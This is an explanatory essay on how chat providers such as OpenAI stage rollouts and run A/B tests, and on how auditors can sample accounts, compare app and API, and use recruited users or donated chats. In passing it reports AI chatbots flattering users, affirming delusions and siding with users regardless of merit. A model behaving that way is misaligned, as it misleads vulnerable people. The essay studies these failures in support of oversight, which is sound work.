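# Staged rollouts and live A/B tests of chat models: what they mean for outside oversight

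## How chat products are changed for some users before others

In chat products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, a person types a message into an app or web page, and a language model (a program trained on a very large body of text) writes the reply. The provider, the company that runs the product, frequently changes it by swapping the model, rewriting the model's instructions, adding tools or adjusting safety filters. Most of these changes reach some users before others. In a staged rollout, the provider releases a change to a growing share of users and can stop or reverse it. In an A/B test, it splits users at random, gives one group the changed product and another the unchanged one, and measures how each group uses it. Either way, several versions of the product, called variants, are live at the same time, and two people may be using different variants without any sign of it on the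 screen.

Search engines were testing changes on some of their users long before chat models existed. *Overlapping Experiment Infrastructure* (Agarwal, O'Brien and Meyer, 2010) reported that Google evaluated almost every change that might affect its users, including changes to ranking algorithms that no user would notice. A 2013 paper by Ron Kohavi and colleagues, which Microsoft summarised in *Large Scale Experimentation at Bing*, said that over 250 experiments ran on Bing on a typical day, with almost every visitor in at least one.

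Chat providers adopted the method, and OpenAI bought one of the companies that sell it. On 2 September 2025, OpenAI announced that it was acquiring Statsig, whose software runs A/B tests and controls gradual releases, and that Statsig's founder would lead engineering for ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex (*Vijaye Raji to become CTO of Applications with acquisition of Statsig*, 2025). The price was $1.1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI buys software testing startup Statsig for $1.1B* (2025). OpenAI was already a customer and said Statsig had "played a central role in how we ship and learn quickly". In a later job advertisement, OpenAI described the software as becoming a company-wide standard that the teams for ChatGPT, model measurement, consumer monetisation and business subscriptions rely on.

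OpenAI's purchase of Statsig helps outsiders understand how ChatGPT's tests work, because Statsig publishes documentation of how its software sorts users into groups. The documentation covers what the software can do, but OpenAI's own settings remain private. Several vendors use the same core design, so it is probably a fair guide to how other providers sort users too.

### From an account to a variant

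To release a change gradually, a provider keeps both the old and new behaviour on its servers and uses a feature flag to select between them. A feature flag is a named switch in the program that the provider can set remotely to be on for everyone, off for everyone, or on for a percentage of eligible accounts. That percentage is called the exposure share.

The software then has to turn "25%" into a yes or a no for one particular account, and give the same answer tomorrow. One might expect it to keep a list of who is in which group. Statsig's does not consult one. It recalculates the answer each time with a hash function, a procedure that turns any piece of text into a very large number. The number looks random, but the same text always produces the same number, and changing a single character produces an unrelated one. The procedure in Statsig's *How Evaluation Works* runs as follows:

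1. Each test or release rule gets its own key, a piece of text known as a salt.
2. The software combines the salt with the account's identifier and applies a standard hash function, SHA-256.
3. It divides the resulting number by 10,000 and keeps the remainder. This is the account's bucket, a number from 0 to 9,999.
4. It looks up which group the bucket belongs to.

For a simple release the last step amounts to a threshold. Spotify's *Feature Flags* gives the example of 1,000 buckets and a 10% rollout, in which buckets 0 to 99 get the change and the remaining 900 do not. With 10,000 buckets and an exposure share *p*, an account gets the change if

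bucket = hash(salt, account identifier) mod 10,000 < 10,000 × *p*.

Suppose a provider wants to try a new set of instructions for its model (the numbers are invented). Someone's account, combined with the salt for this release, hashes to 7,305,882,417. The remainder after division by 10,000 is 2,417. The same person has a second account, which hashes to 912,448,806,038 and so lands in bucket 6,038. The provider raises the exposure share over a week:

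| Day | Exposure share | Buckets with the change | First account (2,417) | Second account (6,038) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1% | 0–99 | old | old |
| Tuesday | 5% | 0–499 | old | old |
| Thursday | 25% | 0–2,499 | new | old |
| Next Monday | 100% | 0–9,999 | new | new |

The first account starts getting the new instructions on Thursday and keeps them, because its bucket never changes and the threshold only rises. From Thursday to Sunday, the same person on the same laptop gets a different version of the product depending on which account they use. A third account would get its own random bucket, with a one in four chance of receiving the new instructions.

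Lowering the share works the same way. If the provider finds a fault on Friday and cuts the share to 5%, the first account returns to the old instructions, and when the share goes back to 25%, the same quarter of users gets the change again. Statsig describes this behavior for a rule that goes from 50% to zero and back to 50%, but the provider must reuse the old rule, since a new rule has a new salt and shuffles everyone. Other vendors' software is less stable. Optimizely's *How bucketing works* calls its assignment "sticky unless reconfigured" and warns that lowering and then raising the traffic to a test can move a user to another variation. So an account keeps its group by default, as long as the provider leaves the settings alone.

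The company running a test can also choose what counts as "the account". Statsig can hash an organisation's identifier instead of a person's, which gives everyone at a firm the same assignment, so ten colleagues who compare notes are seeing only one assignment. An empty identifier is hashed like any other, so all requests without an identifier fall into the same bucket for a given test.

Before using the hash to place an account in an experiment, Statsig checks whether someone at the provider has assigned that account to a group by hand. It then applies rules for whole categories of user, followed by holdouts, which are sets of users the provider keeps on the default product for comparison. A targeting rule can restrict the test further, for instance to paying customers. The account's bucket determines its group only if it passes all these checks. Manual assignment has an innocent use, since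 staff need to try unfinished features, but it would work equally well on an auditor's account if the provider knew which one it was.

Some changes are rolled out by machine rather than by account. Google Cloud describes testing low-level changes, such as those to an operating system's kernel, on individual machines. Typically 1% of Google's fleet is the experimental group and another 1% is the control, and the change is then released in waves. Google's examples concern general infrastructure, not chat models. But if a provider released a change to its model-serving software this way, the version a user got would depend on which machine answered, and one account could see both versions in an afternoon.

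### Many tests at once

Large-scale testing would not work without the salt. Amplitude's *Experiment Evaluation*, the documentation of another testing product, explains that if the software hashed only the user's identifier, anyone who got the treatment in one experiment would get it in every experiment. With a different salt for each test, the first account above can be in bucket 2,417 for the new instructions and bucket 8,852 for a test of the memory feature, and knowing one number does not help predict the other.

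Each independent two-way test doubles the number of possible versions of the product, so twenty tests make 2^20, or 1,048,576. If each test splits accounts evenly, the chance that two accounts get the same version is about one in a million. Twenty is a realistic number of tests. Statsig quotes Paul Ellwood, a data engineering head at OpenAI, as crediting Statsig's software with helping OpenAI scale to "hundreds of experiments across hundreds of millions of users".

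That figure is somewhat inflated. Ellwood did not say how many of the experiments ran at once or how many affected the model's replies; many presumably concerned buttons, prices and menus. Even splits also produce the most variation between accounts. If each of the twenty tests exposes only 5% of accounts, two accounts get the same version in any one test with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and in all twenty with probability 0.905^20, or about 14%. About 36% of accounts would have none of the twenty changes.

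Providers can also keep tests from overlapping. Statsig's software lets them group tests into a layer, and an account's bucket then places it in at most one test in that layer. If the same twenty tests are split into four layers of five, each layer has six possibilities: one of the five changes, or none. That makes 6^4 = 1,296 versions of the product instead of about a million. Testing is slower this way because the tests in a layer have to divide the available users, so companies with many ideas to try prefer to let tests overlap. Agarwal and colleagues gave a similar reason for Google's system, which they built to run more experiments and run them faster.

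Overlap blurs the results for the provider as well. Statsig favours overlapping tests in *Embrace Overlapping A/B Tests and Avoid the Dangers of Isolating Experiments*, but concedes that they make the test and control experiences less concretely defined. The control group for the new instructions contains some people with the new memory feature and some without, so "the unchanged product" is an average over many products. The provider can tolerate this because it has records of who saw what and enough users for the other differences to cancel out, but an outsider with six accounts has neither.

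### Why two accounts may differ

A randomised test is only one possible reason for two accounts to behave differently, so observers should not assume it is the cause.

In a staged rollout the provider has usually decided that everyone eligible will get the change, and only the timing varies. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 for a limited set of organisations. A day later it was rolling out to Business and higher-paying Pro customers, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Subscribers who had to wait were annoyed enough that OpenAI's chief executive apologised, as Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* reported. Most rollouts attract less attention. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) routinely use phrases such as "as it reaches your account", and the company warned users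 of one feature that "some eligible users may not see it right away".

An A/B test, by contrast, helps a provider decide whether it wants a change. Random assignment helps separate the effect of the change from other causes. If everyone got a new model on Monday and complaints fell on Tuesday, the cause might be the model, the news or the end of the school holidays. With two random groups on the same days, those other causes affect both. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between paired replies and patterns of use among the measurements for ChatGPT. Users may learn the outcome of a test without learning much about the change. When OpenAI put a new version of GPT-4o into ChatGPT in August 2024, it said experiments and feedback had shown that users tended to prefer it. Digital Trends (2024) reported that the company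 declined to specify how it differed from the old one.

Sometimes a provider openly compares candidate replies through a side-by-side preference request, which briefly shows one user two replies to the same message and asks them to pick one. Google does this in AI Studio, its site for developers. ChatGPT has introduced such pairs with the words "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT". A user quoted this wording in a complaint on OpenAI's forum, *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*.

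Routing is harder to notice. A router is software that picks which model answers a given message, so two identical accounts can get different models by asking different things. Until September 2026, ChatGPT would move Plus and Pro subscribers from a fast mode to a slower, more deliberate one when a question seemed to need it. OpenAI has retired that feature, but its help pages say ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety. This matters for safety research because a tester who asks about self-harm and one who asks about cooking may be measuring different models under the same name, even if every account setting matches.

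Providers also set some differences by rule, according to subscription, age or region. These are the easiest to find out about, but the details can still be hard to confirm. On 7 October 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 in ChatGPT would be a model named Sol for paying users and a smaller one, GPT-6 Luna, for Free and Go users. In early December, its help page *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* listed the older GPT-5.6 Luna for Free and Go users. OpenAI may have changed its plan, or one page may be wrong; an outsider cannot tell from the pages alone.

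A single release can combine several of these categories. OpenAI's payment feature, ChatGPT Wallet, is rolling out gradually to Pro subscribers who are 18 or older and live in the United States, so access depends on plan, age and region as well as the stage of the rollout. Other differences are hard to classify. When GPT-6.1 Terra arrived in ChatGPT's Work mode in October 2026, OpenAI said that "some Plus and Pro users" might see it among their default settings in place of GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI did not say how it chose those users, and a slow rollout looks the same from outside as a randomised test.

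### Where in the product a change can sit

A chat product has several layers between the user's message and the reply, and a provider can vary any of them for a subset of accounts. One layer is the model's weights, the billions of numbers fixed by training, which can differ between parts of the same app. *OpenAI Brings GPT-6.2 to ChatGPT's Main Chat Tab* (Levytam, 2026) reported that the Chat tab was getting its own tuned version of GPT-6.2 Sol, a model already available elsewhere in ChatGPT. Another layer is the system prompt, text that the provider places before the user's messages and that users rarely see. Statsig reports that many AI companies with business customers use software like its own to give particular customers their own prompts or models. The examples below come from OpenAI's release notes and help page.

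| Layer | What it does | An example of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Produce the text of the reply | A separately tuned GPT-6.2 Sol for the Chat tab |
| System prompt | Sets standing instructions on tone, limits and tools | Prompts for particular business customers |
| Safety classifier | Checks messages and replies for dangerous content or conduct | Extra monitoring in GPT-6 Astra that can pause or stop a conversation |
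| Reasoning effort | Sets how long the model works before it answers | Terra at "Medium" as a default for some users, Sol at "Light" for others |
| Router | Picks the model for each message | A $200 subscriber who uses up the weekly GPT-6 Pro allowance gets GPT-5.6 |
| Memory | Adds facts from the user's earlier chats | Temporary chats with or without personalisation |
| App software | Shows the reply and the controls | The newer model menu offers "Latest", which uses GPT-6.2; the older menu offers GPT-6 in its place |

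In the case in the last row, two subscribers who both selected "Latest" can end up on different models, one on GPT-6.2 and the other on GPT-6, because the new menu has reached only one of their accounts. The two menus show different names, so a tester who writes them down can detect this difference. The router row describes a particular problem for testers, because a long series of test questions can exhaust an allowance, and the later answers then come from another model.

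Layers also interact. Instructions that made replies brief but polite with the old weights may make them curt with the new ones, and a stricter classifier affects a talkative model more than a cautious one. A tester who establishes that two accounts behave differently therefore cannot tell from that alone which of the seven layers differs.

### Why providers work this way

The best argument for gradual release is that in-house tests miss things. Suppose a fault spoils one conversation in 10,000, in a product that handles 100 million conversations a day (again, the numbers are invented). An in-house test of 2,000 conversations has only an 18% chance of encountering it. Releasing the change to 1% of users would produce about 100 cases on the first day, compared with 10,000 in a full launch. The small release would therefore give the company a much better chance of finding the fault than the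 in-house test, with a hundredth of the harm of a full launch.

The argument assumes that someone is looking for the fault. A hundred bad conversations among a million barely change an average satisfaction score. A fault that users enjoy may even raise it, as happened with the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025, which did well in its A/B test. OpenAI concluded afterwards that its evaluations would not catch everything and that real-world use helps it spot problems. That seems right, but OpenAI is also admitting that it does some of its checking on users.

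Safety is not the only motive, and probably not the main one for most tests. The monetisation and subscription teams in OpenAI's job advertisement have commercial aims. Microsoft found long ago, through a modest experiment, that one change to the advertisements on Bing raised revenue by tens of millions of dollars a year without, by its measurements, harming users. Commercial testing is ordinary business practice, but providers design their experiments to answer their own questions, so someone else has to investigate the others.

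### What an outsider needs to know

Some of those other questions are left to external audits, in which people who do not work for the provider and cannot see its internal systems test the product. Journalists, academics and regulators' contractors all conduct these audits, and staged rollouts and A/B tests cause them problems before they type their first prompt.

It may be unclear which version of a model an audit measured. Early reviewers of GPT-6.2 complained in November 2026 that it got stuck in loops and gave up on tasks. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Keverenge, 2026), OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux replied that the company had made substantial changes in the final three to four days before launch, and that some reviewers had missed them. If he is right, those reviewers tested a version that the public never received. Readers of the reviews had no way to check this.

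Even a correct audit finding may be impossible to reproduce, because the version tested may no longer exist. In August 2026 OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers an updated GPT-5.6 Sol under the same name. A tester who ran the same prompts in July and September could get different answers from what looked like the same model, so failing to reproduce the July result in September would not refute it.

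Live tests also raise the question of whether users agreed to take part. One forum user who objected to choosing between two replies wrote, "I do not want to be doing testing for you for free", and responded to the requests by deleting the chat. A user whose account is placed in a test by its bucket number, such as 2,417, sees no request and so can't refuse in this way.

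## Choosing where to test and from how many accounts

Suppose an auditor wants to know how ChatGPT answers people who are losing touch with reality. She can test the app, which those people use, or the API, which lets developers send messages to a model from their own software. Most researchers would use the API because a script can send it thousands of questions overnight, whereas someone testing the app has to log in, paste each question and copy out each reply. However, in several recent comparisons, the API and the app gave different answers.

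### The app and the API behave differently

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested this case both in the ChatGPT app and through the API. They ran 56 conversations, each with 20 replies from the model. ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 each had 14 conversations in the app and 14 through the API. Each set of 14 used the same opening messages, taken from an existing test called SpiralBench. In one, the user has slept for two hours, believes the lifts at home are responding to their thoughts, and wants a plan for making the most of it. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user, with instructions to be trusting and easily led but not to start the delusion. For the app conversations, research assistants relayed every message between Kimi K2 and ChatGPT by hand. They used new accounts with Plus subscriptions, and temporary chats so that one conversation could not influence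 the next.

Two research assistants and GPT-5 graded every reply. They looked for four helpful behaviours, such as disagreeing with the user or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as fact. They rated each instance from 1 to 3, and a reply could contain several instances. The table gives the human graders' total rating per reply, with standard errors in brackets.

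| | Harmful behaviour | Helpful behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
| ChatGPT-4o, app | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| ChatGPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| ChatGPT-5, app | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

ChatGPT-4o scored far worse through the API than in the app. The widest gap was in suggesting outside help, where it scored about 40 times as high in the app. For ChatGPT-5 the difference was reversed, so an auditor cannot test through the API and then apply the same correction to every model.

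Fourteen conversations per condition is a small sample, though. If we treat the four conditions as independent, the gap in ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour (5.3) is about 2.7 times its standard error, which is hard to attribute to chance. For ChatGPT-5, the gap in harmful behaviour (0.3) is less than half its standard error, and the gap in helpful behaviour (1.8) is about 1.8 times its standard error. The evidence for an app–API difference is therefore good for ChatGPT-4o but only suggestive for ChatGPT-5. The two human graders also disagreed a good deal, with a correlation between their ratings of 0.41 across all eight behaviours and only 0.09 for harmful advice. The main results were the same with any of the three graders, so the totals are more trustworthy than the scores for single behaviours.

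Kirgis and colleagues could not establish the cause of the gap, but one possible cause is routing. OpenAI had said that it might move sensitive ChatGPT conversations from GPT-4o to another model, and the researchers found no indication that the API did this. Some of the milder "ChatGPT-4o" replies in the app may therefore have come from a different model.

The API also changed over time. SpiralBench tested both models through the API in mid-August 2025. Kirgis and colleagues compared those results with their own from early October, using the same 14 openings and GPT-5's grades for both. ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour in August, but much more helpful than harmful behaviour in October. ChatGPT-4o hardly changed, so the grader or the simulated user probably did not cause the reversal. The size of the change is less certain, because SpiralBench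 had no human grades for August, and in October the human graders found only about 2.6 times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. The researchers had requested the model under an alias, a stable name that OpenAI can point to different versions, so they could not have detected a switch from their own code.

In September 2026, Wang, Baumann and colleagues published a larger and more tightly controlled comparison, *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*. They put the same questions to seven systems from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, through both the app and the API. The questions came from nine benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a set scoring method. Six cover general knowledge and reasoning, and the others cover social bias, expert knowledge and sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The sycophancy benchmark takes posts from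 a forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and pairs each post with a version that reverses the roles. A model fails if it sides with the writer both times.

The researchers' software waited until every app window and API connection was ready, then submitted each question to all of them within seconds to keep model updates from distorting the comparison. They ran each question five times, turned off memory, and turned off tools such as web search where the app allowed it.

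On average, the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher than the app (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 5.6), with a lead of 1.9 to 4.6 points for each of the seven systems. Some individual results differed much more. On the sycophancy benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API and 44.2% in the app. An auditor who tested only the API would have reported that the model usually avoids siding with both parties, but in the app it sided with both more often than not. In a few cases the app scored higher, as with GPT 5.3 Instant on social bias (93.9% in the app and 91.5% through the API).

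Wang and colleagues tested whether copying the apps' settings would close the accuracy gap between app and API. For five of the models, they added publicly circulated copies of the apps' system prompts to the API requests. The API then became about as inconsistent from run to run as the app, but the average accuracy gap barely moved, from 6.5 points to 6.4. (These figures ignore the direction of each gap, so they are larger than 3.4.) In one case the prompt made the gap much wider, as GPT 5.3 Instant's API score on a sentence-completion benchmark fell from 88.3% to 63.0%, compared with 91.3% in the app. The published prompts may have been out of date or incomplete. The team also varied temperature, which controls how random the wording is, and a related sampling setting, but found no significant effect on accuracy. Changing how long the models reasoned made a significant difference in one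 of eight trials.

The researchers could not confirm that the app and the API were running the same model, even where the model names matched, so it is hard to say why the scores differ. Anyone else who uses the API as a stand-in for the app has the same problem.

Safety filtering can also differ between the app and the API. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) sent 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini in October 2025 for *Dual Standards*. One of their graders, GPT-4o, judged that both apps filtered or softened 18% of replies, compared with 13% for ChatGPT's API and 9% for Gemini's. The ChatGPT gap is only five replies, and the graders agreed weakly with one another. A separate classifier also found more filtering in the apps, but its rates were far higher, at 82% for the apps and 58% for the APIs.

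Anyone making a claim about what people experience in an app should test the app itself. The API is still useful for trying out hundreds of questions cheaply and choosing the few dozen worth putting to the app by hand. It is also the right place to test claims about software that other companies build on it.

### Three accounts per provider

If a provider had placed some of the app accounts in an A/B test, that test might explain part of the app–API gap. Wang and colleagues used the same subscription and network for all their accounts with a given provider, but they state that this does not rule out A/B testing. In an appendix, they examined how much the accounts differed by asking three accounts per provider 200 questions on social bias, three times each, which gave about 600 answers per account.

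| System | Account 1 | Account 2 | Account 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Instant | 93.9% | 90.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Haiku | 83.2% | 84.0% | 82.8% |
| Claude Sonnet | 83.8% | 84.1% | 83.5% |
| Gemini Fast | 91.5% | 91.2% | 91.8% |

The Claude and Gemini accounts were nearly identical. One ChatGPT account scored about 3 points below the others. The researchers calculated an 8% chance of a spread at least that large if the accounts were really alike, and concluded that they had found no statistically reliable difference.

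That may be too reassuring. The paper's statistical test treats the accounts as if each had answered different questions, but all three answered the same 200, which removes much of the random variation between their scores. In the main experiment, two runs of this ChatGPT model in the app agreed 94.5% of the time on whether a given answer was right. If answers vary independently between runs, that implies a standard error of about 0.7 points for each account's score, which makes chance a poor explanation for a 3-point shortfall. The lower-scoring account may have been in an A/B test, or something about its sessions may have differed. The published figures do not settle what caused the shortfall, but they show that the choice of statistical test can affect whether chance looks like a plausible explanation.

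The ChatGPT accounts were also Enterprise accounts. If they belonged to one organisation, any test that assigns variants by organisation would have given them all the same variant.

The appendix also reports a check on whether asking a question in the middle of a long conversation affects the results. For the two systems tested, fresh conversations gave almost the same scores. However, the paper describes its main runs inconsistently. According to the methods section, the researchers opened a new chat for every question, but according to the appendix, they sent all 200 bias questions in one session, with the earlier ones still in view. The similar scores suggest that this made little difference here, but anyone repeating the study would need to know which description is right.

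### How many accounts it takes to meet a variant

Even a perfect comparison of three accounts would miss a variant that none of them had received. The chance of this is easy to calculate. If a provider gives a variant to a share *p* of accounts, one randomly chosen account misses it with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* accounts all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance that at least one account gets the variant, that probability must be no more than 0.05:

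(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*),

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small shares the answer is close to 3 divided by *p*.

| Exposure share | Accounts needed for a 95% chance | Chance that five accounts include the variant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 0.5% |
| 1% | 299 | 4.9% |
| 5% | 59 | 22.6% |
| 10% | 29 | 41.0% |
| 25% | 11 | 76.3% |
| 50% | 5 | 96.9% |

Wang and colleagues had at most five accounts with any provider. If half of users receive a variant, at least one of five accounts will almost certainly receive it, but if only 1% of users do, the chance is 4.9%. A variant given to 1% of ChatGPT's more than 900 million weekly users would still reach more than nine million people.

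Testing the same five accounts every day does not solve this problem, because accounts normally stay in the same bucket while a test lasts. Repeated testing does help with a staged rollout, but by the time the change is likely to have reached one of the five accounts, it has also reached many other people.

The formula also assumes that the auditor will recognise the variant in any account that has it. If her questions would reveal it in only half of those accounts, she should replace *p* with *p*/2, and a 5% variant then takes 119 accounts to detect instead of 59. One account with the variant is also of little use for measuring what the variant does. For a 95% chance of getting at least ten accounts with a 1% variant, she would need about 1,570 accounts.

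The calculation also helps the auditor interpret a negative result. If 59 randomly chosen accounts all behave alike, she can say with 95% confidence that no variant her questions would have revealed was reaching 5% or more of accounts, but not that everyone gets the same product.

### Why more prompts do not make up for few accounts

Answers from one account share whatever is peculiar to that account, such as its variant or its memory of earlier chats, so a second hundred answers from it add little to the first hundred. Adding prompts is easier than adding accounts, but 1,000 answers from five accounts are less informative than 1,000 from 200 accounts.

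Survey statisticians have a standard way to calculate the loss. Let *r* be the correlation between two answers from the same account. It is 0 if the account makes no difference and 1 if all the answers from an account are the same. If a single answer has variance σ², the sum of *m* answers from one account has a variance of *m*σ² from the answers taken separately, plus *m*(*m* − 1)*r*σ² because they tend to err in the same direction. Together these make

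*m*σ² × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

The factor in square brackets is the design effect. Dividing the total number of answers by it gives the number of independent answers that would carry the same information. With *r* = 0.05, which is an assumption for illustration, 1,000 prompts have these values:

| Accounts | Prompts per account | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 200 | 10.95 | 91 |
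| 20 | 50 | 3.45 | 290 |
| 50 | 20 | 1.95 | 513 |
| 200 | 5 | 1.20 | 833 |

However many prompts the auditor sends, *k* accounts can never give her the equivalent of more than *k*/*r* independent answers. For five accounts with *r* = 0.05, the limit is 100, so she would learn less about the average user from a million prompts sent through those accounts than from one prompt sent through each of 200 accounts.

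The right value of *r* depends on the product and the question, and published audits offer little guidance. The three ChatGPT accounts in the appendix by Wang and colleagues imply an *r* of about 0.003, although three accounts can barely support an estimate. With 600 answers per account, even so small an *r* nearly triples the variance, so the 1,800 answers give only about as much information as 600 independent ones. The same calculation shows no sign of lost precision for Claude and Gemini.

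If an auditor sends only five prompts to each account, she learns little about any one of them. Suppose the normal product gives a dangerous answer 1% of the time, a variant does so 10% of the time, and 2 of 200 accounts have the variant (the numbers are invented). After five prompts each, about ten normal accounts and probably only one variant account will have given a dangerous answer. The auditor can't yet tell which is which, but she can send another 100 prompts to each of these accounts. A normal account should then give about one more dangerous answer, and a variant account about ten. The two rounds take roughly 2,100 prompts, whereas sending 105 to every account would take 21,000. She may still miss a variant account that gave no dangerous answers in the first round, so it would be sensible to use more accounts or a slightly longer first round.

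### Test accounts, recruited users and donated chats

The auditor now needs a few hundred accounts. She can open them herself, pay people to run her prompts on their own accounts, or ask people to donate their past conversations.

| | Fresh test accounts | Recruited users | Donated conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Opening and maintaining every account | Paying each person for a short session | Paying donors, then cleaning the data |
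| Realism | Low, unless the tester builds up a history | Real accounts, artificial questions | Real accounts and real questions |
| Control over prompts | Full | Good, for a short list | None |
| Personalisation | None at first, then whatever the tester adds | Real, but mostly hidden from the tester | Real, and partly visible in the history |
| Privacy risk | Very low | Moderate, as replies may draw on private memories | High |

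**Test accounts** give the cleanest experiments. In the largest recent example, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days after the 2024 US election. GPT-4o operated each account as one of 14 invented characters. Among accounts with the same character, the researchers randomly changed the apparent age, gender or location of some and kept everything else the same, so they could attribute differences in what X showed to that one detail. Researchers can't do this with real people, because they can't change a person's age while keeping their habits the same.

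The accounts took some effort to keep alive. The team opened them gradually, built in human-looking pauses and gave each one an internet address that matched its supposed location, and X could still lock or suspend them. Chat providers also resist automation. Lipphardt and colleagues gave up on it when the apps would not accept their script's messages, and typed everything in by hand. (Terms of service may forbid automated testing as well.)

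Morosini and colleagues consider test accounts cheaper than human participants, and for 24 days of browsing they surely are. For a short test of a chat app, human participants may well be cheaper. If a subscription costs $20 a month, 299 paid accounts cost almost $6,000. Paying 299 existing subscribers $3 each for 15 minutes costs about $900, plus the recruitment company's fee. These prices are assumptions, but their ratio would have to change a lot to reverse the conclusion.

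**Recruited users** also bring the personal history that fresh accounts lack. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Angelina Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users $12 an hour to paste prompts into their own accounts and copy back the replies. (Jennifer Wang, not Angelina, led the benchmark study.) The users' accounts gave much more varied answers than the API. When asked to recommend companies, the API named Tesla 93% of the time and the users' accounts 35%. Between them, the users' accounts gave all four possible answers to one medical question.

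The paper attributes the variety to personalisation, and much of it probably is. But its design cannot separate the effects of personalisation from those of variants, since 800 people will be spread over whatever tests the provider is running. The later benchmark study also found that apps differ from APIs even with memory turned off. To isolate variants, an auditor could ask half of the participants to use a temporary chat without personalisation, since any variety that remained there would have to come from something else.

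Participants' patience also limits how many prompts each person can run. Angelina Wang and colleagues stopped at 13 because people dropped out of longer pilot surveys. For many purposes this limit matters little, because running a few prompts on each of many accounts is more informative anyway. But it rules out tests like the 20-reply conversations about delusions, which would also be unpleasant for volunteers.

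The same researchers tried to imitate personalisation by adding old chat histories or invented user profiles to API requests. Answers became more varied, and the invented profiles produced more variety than real users' accounts did. So simulated histories are a useful stress test, but an auditor should not assume without checking that they match real users.

Results from very small groups of users can mislead. Fedorinina, Fattakhova and colleagues (2026), in *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?*, had 15 volunteers fill in 11 psychological questionnaires and then put the same ones to the chatbots they regularly used. For every volunteer, the chatbot's scores on 40 scales correlated with the person's own, with coefficients between 0.44 and 0.88. That might mean chatbots adapt to their users, or equally that some scales draw high scores from nearly everybody, human or chatbot.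 Comparing each person's scores with those of a stranger's chatbot would help distinguish these explanations.

**Donated conversations** are the only one of the three that can show how a chatbot behaved in the past. If users report that a chatbot behaved strangely in March, a test begun in April can't recreate the March version, but people still have their old chats. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people obtained their chat histories under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which entitles them to a copy of their personal data. The files recorded the time of each message and the model that produced the reply. An auditor could use such records to see which donors moved to a newly named model and when. The records probably wouldn't show a change to the system prompt if the model's name stayed the same.

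Among 300 donors, there is about a 95% chance that at least one was given a variant shown to 1% of users, if the donors were a random sample of users and all were active while the variant ran. Neither condition is likely to hold fully. According to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), which draws on the same histories, the donors were people on the recruitment site Prolific who described themselves as regular ChatGPT users. Donors also asked about different things, so an auditor might find only a few conversations on the subject she is investigating.

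The evidence on who donates chats is mixed. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), users of the companion app Character.AI were more likely to share their chats if they had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single. The heaviest users and those with higher well-being were less likely to. A study of emotional harm would need to correct for these differences, as the researchers tried to do. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) compared 425 people who donated further data with 342 who did not, and found almost the same rate of ChatGPT use in both groups. However, all of them had already shared their ChatGPT histories once, so this is weak evidence about people who would never share them.

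Payments to donors can be low. For *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), researchers paid 36 students $10 each for their complete histories. Privacy is a bigger concern. The GDPR files in *Bowling with ChatGPT* could include names, phone numbers and email addresses, and removing those does not remove what people typed. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) used 202,590 donated conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria to study how much such logs reveal about users' health. Anonymising the data can also take away donors' control over it. Participants in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) had to accept that nobody could delete their histories on request later, because the researchers kept no record of whose they were. The Character.AI study gave donors more control in one respect, since its software let them review and black out passages on their own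 computers before sending anything.

Most audits of a live product would do best to start with recruited users, a short list of prompts and as many accounts as the budget allows. Test accounts are better for follow-up, because the auditor can control what differs between them and hold long conversations. I would use donated chats only for questions about the past.

### Variants that a sample cannot reach

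All the numbers above depend on the sampled accounts being eligible for the variant. Suppose a provider tests a variant on 20% of its users in Brazil and nowhere else, and Brazil has 5% of its users. Then 1% of users worldwide get the variant, so 299 accounts chosen at random worldwide would probably include at least one that has it. Sampling 14 accounts in Brazil would give about the same chance of finding the variant, while sampling 1,000 in California would give no chance at all.

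Most audits are closer to the Californian case than their size suggests. The 800 recruited users all lived in the United States. Jennifer Wang and colleagues used one subscription type per provider and sent everything from one network. Auditors who open new accounts also can't test a variant limited to people who joined more than a year ago, unless they wait a year or recruit someone with an older account.

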